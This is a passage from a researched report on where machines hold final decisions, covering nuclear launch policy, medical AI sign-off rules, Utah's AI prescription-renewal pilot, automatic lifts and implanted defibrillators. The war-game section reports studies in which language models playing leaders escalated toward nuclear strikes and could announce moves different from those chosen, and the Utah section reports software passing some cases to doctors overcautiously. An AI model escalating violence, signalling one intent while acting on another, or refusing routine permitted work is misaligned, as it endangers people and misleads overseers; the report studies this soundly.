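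A much more reliable machine would change the result, but it would be very hard to show that a machine was reliable enough. If one ran for 40 years without a false launch, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a false launch was below about 7% a year. Regulators had millions of departures to study before they let airlines drop the flight engineer, and even implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart without anyone's approval, build up a record across many patients. Engineers can simulate nuclear attacks, but they can't include surprises that nobody has thought of.

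Catastrophic stakes are a better explanation here than in any of the earlier fields. Washington's metro had decades of ordinary service to weigh against its one crash, but nuclear launch offers no such record, and the first serious error could leave no chance to fix the system. Union opposition and cost, the usual alternative explanations, account for little because no launch officers' union is blocking automation and the software would cost little compared with the missiles.

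Self-interest is also a reason, because the leaders who would have to approve an automatic system would lose their power to it. Soviet leaders had a working design for most of such a system and still wanted a person to switch it on.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Edwards (2023) reported in *Lawmakers Propose Bicameral Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act* that four members of Congress wanted to make this law. Their bill, which did not pass, would have barred federal money for a launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, reported in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that Congress instead put a policy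 into the 2025 defence act that allows AI in early warning and communications but leaves the final authorisation to humans.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement is narrower than the American promise of 2022, which also covered the information the decision is based on.

A year later, the UN General Assembly asked for more in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December. It called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies ruling out systems that start a launch decision on their own. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* points out that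 every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained.

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia both voted in committee against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear weapons. The American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The same worry may explain its vote on the nuclear resolution, since the United States had already accepted the principle of human control. The nuclear resolution also goes well beyond the launch decision to cover warning and communications systems that nuclear states are modernising and would rather not discuss.

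In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would not stop AI from choosing targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

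Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

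The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the promise is weaker. "Involved" could describe a president who studies the evidence for an hour or an officer who presses a button when a light comes on. "Major" is also open to argument. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

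### Why nobody can check

Arms control has mostly dealt with things that inspectors can count. Missile silos are visible from space, and the United States and Russia had rules for inspecting each other's missiles until their last treaty on long-range weapons expired in 2026. Launch software is much harder to inspect. The same computers could run a version that waits for a human decision or one that doesn't, and a technician could replace one with the other after the inspectors left.

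Governments also have a good reason to keep inspectors out. Anyone who understood a country's command system well enough to confirm that a human controls it might also learn how to disable it. Perimeter had been in operation for about eight years before the public outside Russia heard much about it.

An inspector with complete access to the software could confirm that a launch needs the president's code, but not that the president would do more than accept the software's recommendation. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, and governments have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. It warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out better ones. Park argued that commercial AI could gain real authority over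 managers in this way, and a president with ten minutes to decide is far more rushed than most managers.

Some measures would help without solving the inspection problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems for dangers that AI introduces. A government has reason to do this honestly, since it would suffer from its own false launch. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That would give a leader more time to decide, and other countries could partly observe the change if it involved taking missiles off alert.

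### Language models play at nuclear war

Defence ministries are exploring how AI could help them analyse and plan in a crisis. Researchers have therefore begun to test how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the copies picked from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, now long out of date, tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

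Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time led rival nuclear superpowers through crises such as a test of an alliance or a fear of a first strike. On each turn, a model had to:

- assess the situation and its opponent
- predict the opponent's next move
- announce what it intended to do
- choose what it would actually do, which could be different.

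Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack, but they showed little sign of the taboo that has helped restrain human leaders. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to concede or withdraw.

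Time limits changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games against rivals when there was no deadline, but a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne writes that one model, evidently GPT-5.2, seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat.

These percentages are unreliable as forecasts. Each model played only a dozen games against rivals. The script gave one of the two countries a risk-taking leader, and every game produced a winner, which may have made compromise look like losing. No humans played the same game for comparison, but Payne cites an earlier study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

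A model's instructions also affect its advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes, neither of which required retraining, substantially reduced escalation in a war game taken from earlier research. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use models as advisers, but it also means that a model's advice can depend on choices its user may not know about, such as how somebody worded the instructions or whether they mentioned a deadline. A president deciding whether to launch would always have a deadline and would have no time to rephrase the question.

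## Why must a physician still sign?

Researchers have compared computers with doctors on real patients for more than fifty years, and the computers have often done as well or better. Physicians still sign most diagnoses and prescriptions, partly because the law requires it and partly because the early programs saved so little work that few physicians wanted to use them.

### Programs that matched the doctors

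In 1972 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds published a trial of a program that diagnosed the cause of sudden abdominal pain. A doctor examined each patient and filled in a form, and the program used the answers to pick the most likely condition from a short list. The program was right for 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

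The program used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of patients with such pain have appendicitis and the other 70% have pain that will pass by itself. Pain low on the right side occurs in 70% of the first group and 25% of the second, and a rigid abdomen in 60% and 10%. For a patient with both signs, the program multiplies:

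appendicitis: 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.126

pain that will pass: 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0175

The probability of appendicitis is 0.126 ÷ (0.126 + 0.0175), or 88%.

The real frequencies came from patients in Leeds, and the program was less accurate in some other places. In a study of more than 16,000 patients at eight British hospitals, published in 1986, doctors used the program for advice. The share of correct first diagnoses rose from 46% to 65%, and unnecessary operations fell by nearly half. Critics thought much of the improvement came from the form, which made junior doctors ask every question and could be used without the computer.

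MYCIN, a Stanford University program, chose antibiotics for serious infections by applying several hundred if-then rules. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford infectious-disease specialists also evaluated. No hospital ever used MYCIN for routine care.

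Both programs needed a doctor to collect the evidence. De Dombal's required a doctor to press on the patient's abdomen, and MYCIN's user had to type in answers to a long series of questions, at a time when hospitals kept their records on paper. A doctor who had done this work had usually almost reached a decision. An accurate result also doesn't help if the doctor ignores it. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a 2019 review, describes a system that improved the detection of hidden psychiatric illness, but physicians did not reliably act on its results.

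### The heart trace

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The computer reads this signal directly, so nobody has to enter data. Engineers began writing programs to interpret ECGs around 1960. For decades, the machines have printed a suggested diagnosis on the trace within seconds, but a physician is still supposed to confirm or correct the diagnosis.

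The programs were not quite accurate enough to go unchecked. In 1991 a European group led by Jos Willems tested nine of them against eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases. The typical program classified 69.7% correctly and the typical cardiologist 76.3%, though the best programs came close to the cardiologists. A 2004 study examined 1,085 patients whose ECGs a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. The label was wrong for 35%. For about a quarter of the mislabelled patients, the ordering physician failed to correct the error, and some took blood thinners or other drugs they didn't need. The study supports keeping the physician's check but also shows that it often fails.

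Physicians also have a financial reason to keep reading ECGs. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays one fee for recording the trace and another for a physician's interpretation and written report. A computer printout does not qualify for the second fee. That fee is less than $10, but American doctors read tens of millions of ECGs a year. In 1992, Congress ended the separate interpretation fee for ECGs done alongside an office visit, then restored it in 1994.

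Newer software has outperformed some of the people who read heart recordings. In a 2025 study of 14,606 patients who wore heart monitors, AI missed a critical rhythm problem in about 0.3% of patients and human technicians in 4.4%, although the AI raised more false alarms. The researchers proposed bypassing the technicians, who had no right to make the diagnosis, and sending the AI's report directly to a physician, who would still make it.

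### What the rules require

Every American state requires a licence to practise medicine. Most state laws assume that prescribers are licensed humans, and some states have recently legislated to keep it that way, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Federal law separately requires a prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law". That practitioner need not be a physician. Utah, for example, lets some nurse practitioners, pharmacists, psychologists and physician assistants prescribe, so physicians have already lost part of their monopoly to other people.

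Payment rules reinforce the licensing requirement. Medicare generally pays for a diagnostic test only if the practitioner treating the patient ordered it, so a clinic that let software order tests would have trouble getting paid.

The rules for software also favour keeping a professional involved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, normally has to review a device before a company sells it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption, issued in January 2026. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

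- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
- Its purpose is to display or analyse medical information.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition excludes programs that read X-rays or heart traces, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. A program that suggests a treatment from a patient's written record may qualify. Until this year, such a program had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA's new guidance says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions.

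A company can avoid FDA review by designing its software so that a professional can check the recommendations, but it loses the exemption if it removes the professional. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let a clinician do, so a program stays exempt even if a clinician accepts every recommendation unread. The rule therefore encourages companies to keep the sign-off but does not ensure that clinicians use it to make a decision.

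### Who pays when the advice is wrong

A patient who sues an American doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell short of the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused harm. In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this implies for a doctor with an AI adviser. In simplified form, if the patient is harmed:

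| The AI recommends | The doctor follows it | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Probably liable | Probably not liable |

On this analysis, the safest course for doctors is to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. They would then have little reason to use AI for its most valuable purpose, finding the patients for whom standard care is wrong.

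Ordinary people seem to judge doctors differently. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. They varied whether an AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. The jurors judged doctors most favorably when the AI recommended the standard dose and the doctor gave it. Rejecting the AI's advice to give an unusual dose gave doctors no comparable protection. The jurors treated agreement with the AI as a sign of reasonable care in itself.

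Radiologists may face more pressure to agree with AI. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 mock jurors a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty. The share fell to 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to 73% if the AI had spotted it. A similar case about lung cancer produced the same pattern. Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told how often the AI was wrong.

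A later experiment by the same group suggests how a radiologist could reduce the risk. About three quarters of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already on the screen. About half blamed a radiologist who had read it first without the AI and then again with the AI's result. Reading the scan twice takes longer, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the software.

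The experiments used short written cases, while real juries hear experts and argue with one another. Still, the results make liability a doubtful explanation for the signature. Fear of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to agree with the machine or to read everything twice, but it doesn't create a rule that a doctor must be involved. Software companies have a reason to want such a rule, because if the product only advises, the doctor who signs is the obvious person to sue.

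### The eye test whose maker accepted liability

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. The software checks that the pictures are good enough, then reports that the patient should either see an eye specialist or repeat the test in a year.

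In the trial behind the approval, IDx-DR caught 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. About 24% of the patients had the disease, so in a group of 1,000:

- 240 have the disease. The test catches 209 and misses 31.
- 760 do not. The test clears 689 and sends 71 to a specialist unnecessarily.

The company's founder, the eye surgeon Michael Abràmoff, argued that whoever makes an autonomous diagnosis should be responsible for it. His company accepted liability for the system's errors and bought malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, has taken the same view of autonomous AI, a position that protects its members from blame for results they had no part in. Since 2021 the test has had its own billing code, which does not require a physician to interpret the result.

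IDx-DR is strong evidence that contracts and insurance can resolve liability, but its task was unusually well suited to automation. The disease develops slowly, the software checks only for that disease, and a positive result leads to an appointment rather than treatment. Most primary care clinics had no eye specialist to displace, and specialists stood to gain patients.

Removing the signature didn't create much demand. A study of American insurance claims found only about 15,000 for this kind of test by mid-2023, though about 38 million Americans have diabetes. A clinic still has to buy a camera, train someone to use it and find the patients.

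### Why the sedation machine failed

Sedasys, made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It tracked oxygen levels, breathing, blood pressure and heart rhythm, and prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset. If the patient was slow to respond or oxygen levels fell, it reduced or stopped the drug without waiting for approval.

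An anaesthetist could add from several hundred dollars to $2,000 to the price of a colonoscopy, while Sedasys, an automated sedation machine, cost around $150 per procedure. The American Society of Anesthesiologists fought the machine. An FDA advisory panel backed it in 2009, but the agency rejected it in 2010 and approved it only in 2013, after an appeal. Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016 because of poor sales.

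Opposition from the anaesthesia profession, which is often blamed for the failure of Sedasys, delayed the company by years and probably helped to produce the narrow terms of the approval. Hospitals could use Sedasys only on fairly healthy adults, for a few procedures and at light to moderate levels of sedation. An anaesthesia professional also had to be immediately available, so hospitals could not save the whole cost of one.

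But the buyers were hospitals and the gastroenterologists who perform colonoscopies, not anaesthetists. Many of them preferred deeper sedation, which keeps patients still and which Sedasys was not allowed to give. Insurers usually paid the anaesthetist's bill separately, so a hospital that bought Sedasys took on a new expense while the insurer saved money. Some gastroenterology practices also employed anaesthetists and earned a share of their fees. Poor sales are therefore the better explanation, and resistance was one of their causes. A machine that could sedate anyone, to any depth, would have better tested the profession's power.

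### Approvals, denials and normal X-rays

Some newer arrangements let a machine approve a request but not deny it. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. The state had already reserved denials for licensed professionals. The new act bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a physician or other competent licensed professional to make that judgment. It still allows software to speed up approvals. It can't guarantee that the physician thinks about each case, since a doctor can sign denials in bulk.

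In Europe, software can report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022. It issues a final report when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and sends the rest to a radiologist.

Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, comparing its results with the judgment of specialist radiologists:

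| | Abnormal X-rays (1,100) | Normal X-rays (429) |
|---|---|---|
| Software would sign off as normal | 10 | 120 |
| Software would send to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 |

The system flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' original reports had flagged 72.3%. It reached that rate by classifying very few X-rays as normal. It would have spared radiologists about one X-ray in twelve, but 10 of the 130 it cleared were abnormal, one of them critically. The reduction in workload should be larger in general practice, where most chest X-rays are normal.

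The two arrangements handle dangerous errors in opposite ways. Wrongly denying a treatment is usually worse for the patient than wrongly approving one, and California allows only a human to deny it. With X-rays, the worse error is missing a disease, and ChestLink can do that with nobody checking. European regulators accepted this because the software rarely makes that error. In 2020 the two main American radiology organisations told the FDA that it was too early to let software read images autonomously.

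### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 that can suspend state rules for a company testing an AI product. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions under this arrangement. A patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national database for a newer prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The software either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The service costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, compared with $39 for a Doctronic video appointment.

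The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs and reduces physician review in stages. A physician approves each of the first 250 patients' renewals before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% each month. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed two drugs and now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can leave the first stage.

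Utah published results from the first five months in May, when a doctor was still approving everything. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages. Scaled to 1,000 requests, and assuming that every case the software passed on was for a clinical reason, they look like this:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
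|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
| | Neither was satisfied | 22 |
| Passed to a doctor (280) | Right to do so | 193 |
| | Overly cautious | 87 |

The state and the company can fairly point out that 97% of the recommended renewals satisfied at least one physician. But a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so that figure could only go up from the first reviewer's 91%. A second review of the other 655 cases might have produced some new objections. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and agreement between doctors doesn't establish good results for patients. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other and that an outside evaluation had begun.

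About three months into the trial, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Because a physician approved every renewal, the early results are weak evidence of how safe the later stages will be. They are most useful for estimating what the physician adds. For every 1,000 requests, removing the physician would at worst let through about 22 renewals that neither reviewer thought the information supported.

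In the later stages, every prescription still goes out under a licensed physician's name, even if that physician never saw it. The Utah office says these doctors' licensing standards are unchanged, but the Doctronic contract suspends professional discipline for a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. A pharmacist can stop a renewal and refer it to a doctor, but the named physician no longer has meaningful final authority over it.

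The physician's name gives an injured patient someone to sue. Patients keep all their legal remedies, and companies must either carry malpractice cover for AI or insure themselves. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled how much of the blame falls on the software company, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

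ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has since gone further, with Nolla Health's app allowed to write first prescriptions for acne creams for adults. Physicians approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a physician reviews the app's prescriptions daily, and after that a physician will check a weekly sample. The app can choose only from treatments approved beforehand, and it may not treat severe acne or prescribe pills. Although a first prescription sounds like a bigger step than a renewal, this trial may be safer than the renewals because a wrong cream does less harm than a wrong blood thinner.

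### Safety, access and income

In an April letter, Utah's medical licensing board said it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after the state had made it, and asked for the trial to stop (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The letter quotes the state's description of the software's work as "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had thoroughly vetted the company's safety plan. The board and the department have since set up a joint working group.

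In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the medical case for requiring a physician's signature. The list of drugs includes blood thinners, which are dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months, so a drug that was right at the last visit may be wrong now. The AMA also says that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

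Smith's argument is strongest if the alternative to the software is an appointment with a doctor who knows the patient, but often it isn't. Doctronic points out that clinicians commonly renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient at all, and its software at least asks about new symptoms. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) made this comparison in considering whether the software should be required to have access to a patient's full health record. It weighed the advantages of the record against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. But doctors who renew prescriptions for their own patients normally have that record, while the software relies on what patients remember to mention.

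Automated renewals could improve access for patients who have no doctor nearby. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, says that failing to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting the prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths, but his definition of friction includes being unable to afford the drug, which a quick renewal doesn't fix. Automated renewals must therefore be able to prevent considerably fewer deaths than that, and Utah has not yet measured how many.

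Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from doctors and other health workers who fear for their income. They do have a financial interest, as the anaesthetists did, but renewals are a poor example of it, because doctors complain about them and often earn nothing for them. Their income is more at risk from what might be automated next. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, hopes to automate ordering tests and analysing results too, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

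### Bills to let AI prescribe

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Gerke, one of the three professors who analysed liability in 2019, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed FDA review, and whether federal law lets software prescribe at all. Each prescription presumably carries a physician's name to address the second question. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency said it had authorised no AI chatbots but has indicated that it will mostly leave such products alone.

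U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would count AI as a practitioner who may prescribe a drug if a state statute authorises the AI to prescribe it and the FDA has approved or cleared the AI. Doctronic would fail the FDA condition today, and a temporary waiver might not count as authorisation by statute. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI newswatch* noted that an earlier, similar bill from the same sponsor, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, died in committee without discussion. By April 2026 the new bill had no cosponsors and had not moved since its referral to committee in January 2025, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*.

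Change is more likely to come through state legislatures. Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) proposes a new licence for AI that provides medical care, which would require the patient's informed consent and insurance equivalent to a doctor's malpractice cover. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on this template. Such a licence would let a company take responsibility for its software directly, as IDx-DR's maker chose to do, and state law would no longer require a physician's name on a prescription that no physician had read.

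## Where were machines given the final word?

Machines already run lifts, shock failing hearts, clear cervical smears and call tennis balls out without a person approving each decision. Utah would be following these precedents if it stopped requiring a physician's name on prescriptions. The earlier changes all met resistance, which lasted two years in one case and several decades in another.

### The lift operator

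A lift operator once drove the car with a handle, stopped it level with the landing, and worked the doors. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time, as the historian Lee Gray describes in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. From the 1890s, private houses and then small apartment buildings had push-button lifts that passengers could run themselves. These lifts suited only quiet buildings, because the car answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if it moved slowly.

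In 1925 three engineers at the lift manufacturer Otis applied for patents on a system that fixed both problems. A car could now collect everyone going the same way and stop accurately at high speed. Otis offered one version with no operator and another, used in busy buildings, in which an operator pressed the buttons, closed the doors and started the car. Gray quotes a 1927 estimate that running two lifts around the clock took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year, so owners already had a reason to want the version without an operator.

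Self-service lifts came to busy offices only after the Second World War. Otis installed an electronically controlled system in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois, and said it was the first to make self-service practical in busy offices. The system sent more cars up in the morning and down in the evening. It cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators, according to Time's *Goods & Services*.

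Passengers took longer to accept automatic lifts. In 1954 the manufacturer Westinghouse introduced a recorded voice that told people to press a button or let go of the door. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes The New Yorker's explanation that the public "remains leery of" self-service lifts. So owners of new buildings were putting operators in automatic lifts until tenants dared to press the buttons themselves.

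### What the 1945 strike changed

Popular histories often credit a September 1945 strike by New York's lift operators with ending their occupation. According to WFDD's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, and building owners then demanded a change. Gizmodo goes further, writing that "everything changed" in 1945.

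The numbers don't fit that story well. Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported that both sides had accepted arbitration by the strike's fifth day. New York still had 35,000 lift operators in 1950. By late 1963 the number had fallen to 10,000, according to a union president quoted in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The president expected the job to disappear within another decade. The strike gave owners a stronger motive to automate, but they still needed a system that could handle a crowded office tower, and passengers who were willing to use it.

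The strike may have had more effect on labour law. Parziale (2021), a thesis on this strike and a dockworkers' strike at about the same time, argues that the solidarity between workers alarmed employers, who then secured the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The act restricted sympathy strikes, which had been one of the unions' most effective tactics.

The lift operators' union survived the loss of their jobs because it also represented other building workers. Striking operators founded Local 32B in 1934, and in 1976 it was still the largest branch of its national union, with 42,801 members, according to Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008). New York's subway conductors have a single employer and a contract that protects two-person crews, but lift operators worked for many landlords, any of whom could order automatic lifts for a new building.

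Automation very rarely eliminates a job completely. Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but mostly because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because another technology replaced it, as with telegraph operators. Lift operator was the only occupation whose disappearance Bessen attributed largely to automation.

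Bessen found that automation usually removes only part of a job, and the remaining part can grow. In the 19th century, machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cheaper cloth sold much better. This couldn't happen to lift operators once a ride needed no operator. The finding suggests that it is normal for a human to stay on after decades of automation, and that the five contested fields are unusual in how long people have argued about it. But Bessen counted occupations rather than decisions, so the finding doesn't show that machines rarely get the final word.

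### Why no doctor approves the shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main pumping chambers quiver instead of beating, and the person collapses within seconds. An electric shock can restore the rhythm if it comes quickly. In animal experiments published in 1899, shocks stopped working once fibrillation had lasted more than two minutes, according to *Defibrillation in children*. Modern resuscitation can extend that time, but the chance of survival still falls with every minute.

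An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart through a wire and delivers a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm. Michel Mirowski began developing one in Baltimore in 1969, after his mentor died of a sudden heart rhythm problem. *History of the implantable cardioverter–defibrillator in Germany* reports that a large pacemaker company halted the project. The best-known critic was Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who had improved the defibrillators used in hospitals. *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8* (Chaikhouni, 2010) recounts that in 1972 Lown called the implant "an imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application". Lown thought the few patients at risk would do better in a coronary care unit, with drugs or with surgery. He objected to the treatment, and his objection had little to do with whether a machine should decide.

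Surgeons at Johns Hopkins Hospital implanted the first implantable defibrillator in February 1980, and the FDA approved the device in 1985. Randomised trials then established which patients benefit.

A wrong decision in either direction can kill the patient, so high stakes might seem a reason to require a doctor's approval. But the patient may be asleep at home when the heart fails, and waiting for a doctor would usually be fatal. The two possible errors are also very unequal. The device should shock when

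p × harm of missing fibrillation > (1 − p) × harm of an unnecessary shock

where p is the probability that the heart is fibrillating. If missing it is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary shock, the device should act whenever p is above about 1%. For nuclear launch the inequality runs the other way. If a launch on a false alarm is ten times as bad as failing to respond at once to a real attack, a leader should launch only when at least 91% sure. High stakes favour a human veto when acting is the more dangerous mistake, and an automatic response when waiting is.

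Unnecessary shocks are still a serious problem. They hurt and may injure the heart. In 2008 James Daubert and colleagues reported that 11.5% of the 719 patients with defibrillators in one large trial had received at least one unnecessary shock. Early devices recognised only fibrillation, and doctors could not adjust them, according to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*. Newer devices use more complex rules to tell dangerous rhythms from harmless ones.

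Doctors can also change when the device acts. In a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, Arthur Moss and colleagues set some defibrillators to treat only very fast heart rates. Compared with the usual settings, this cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. Many fast rhythms stop by themselves, so the usual settings had triggered treatment too soon. The device has final authority over each shock, but a doctor chooses the patient and the settings, the patient consents to the operation, and a doctor can switch the device off later.

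The defibrillators in airports and railway stations divide the decision differently. The machine analyses the heart rhythm and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock could treat. On most models a bystander then has to press a button, after making sure that nobody is touching the patient. The bystander can withhold the shock but cannot give one that the machine has not approved. In practice the machine makes nearly all of the decision, since few bystanders could judge a heart rhythm.

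### A quarter of the smears

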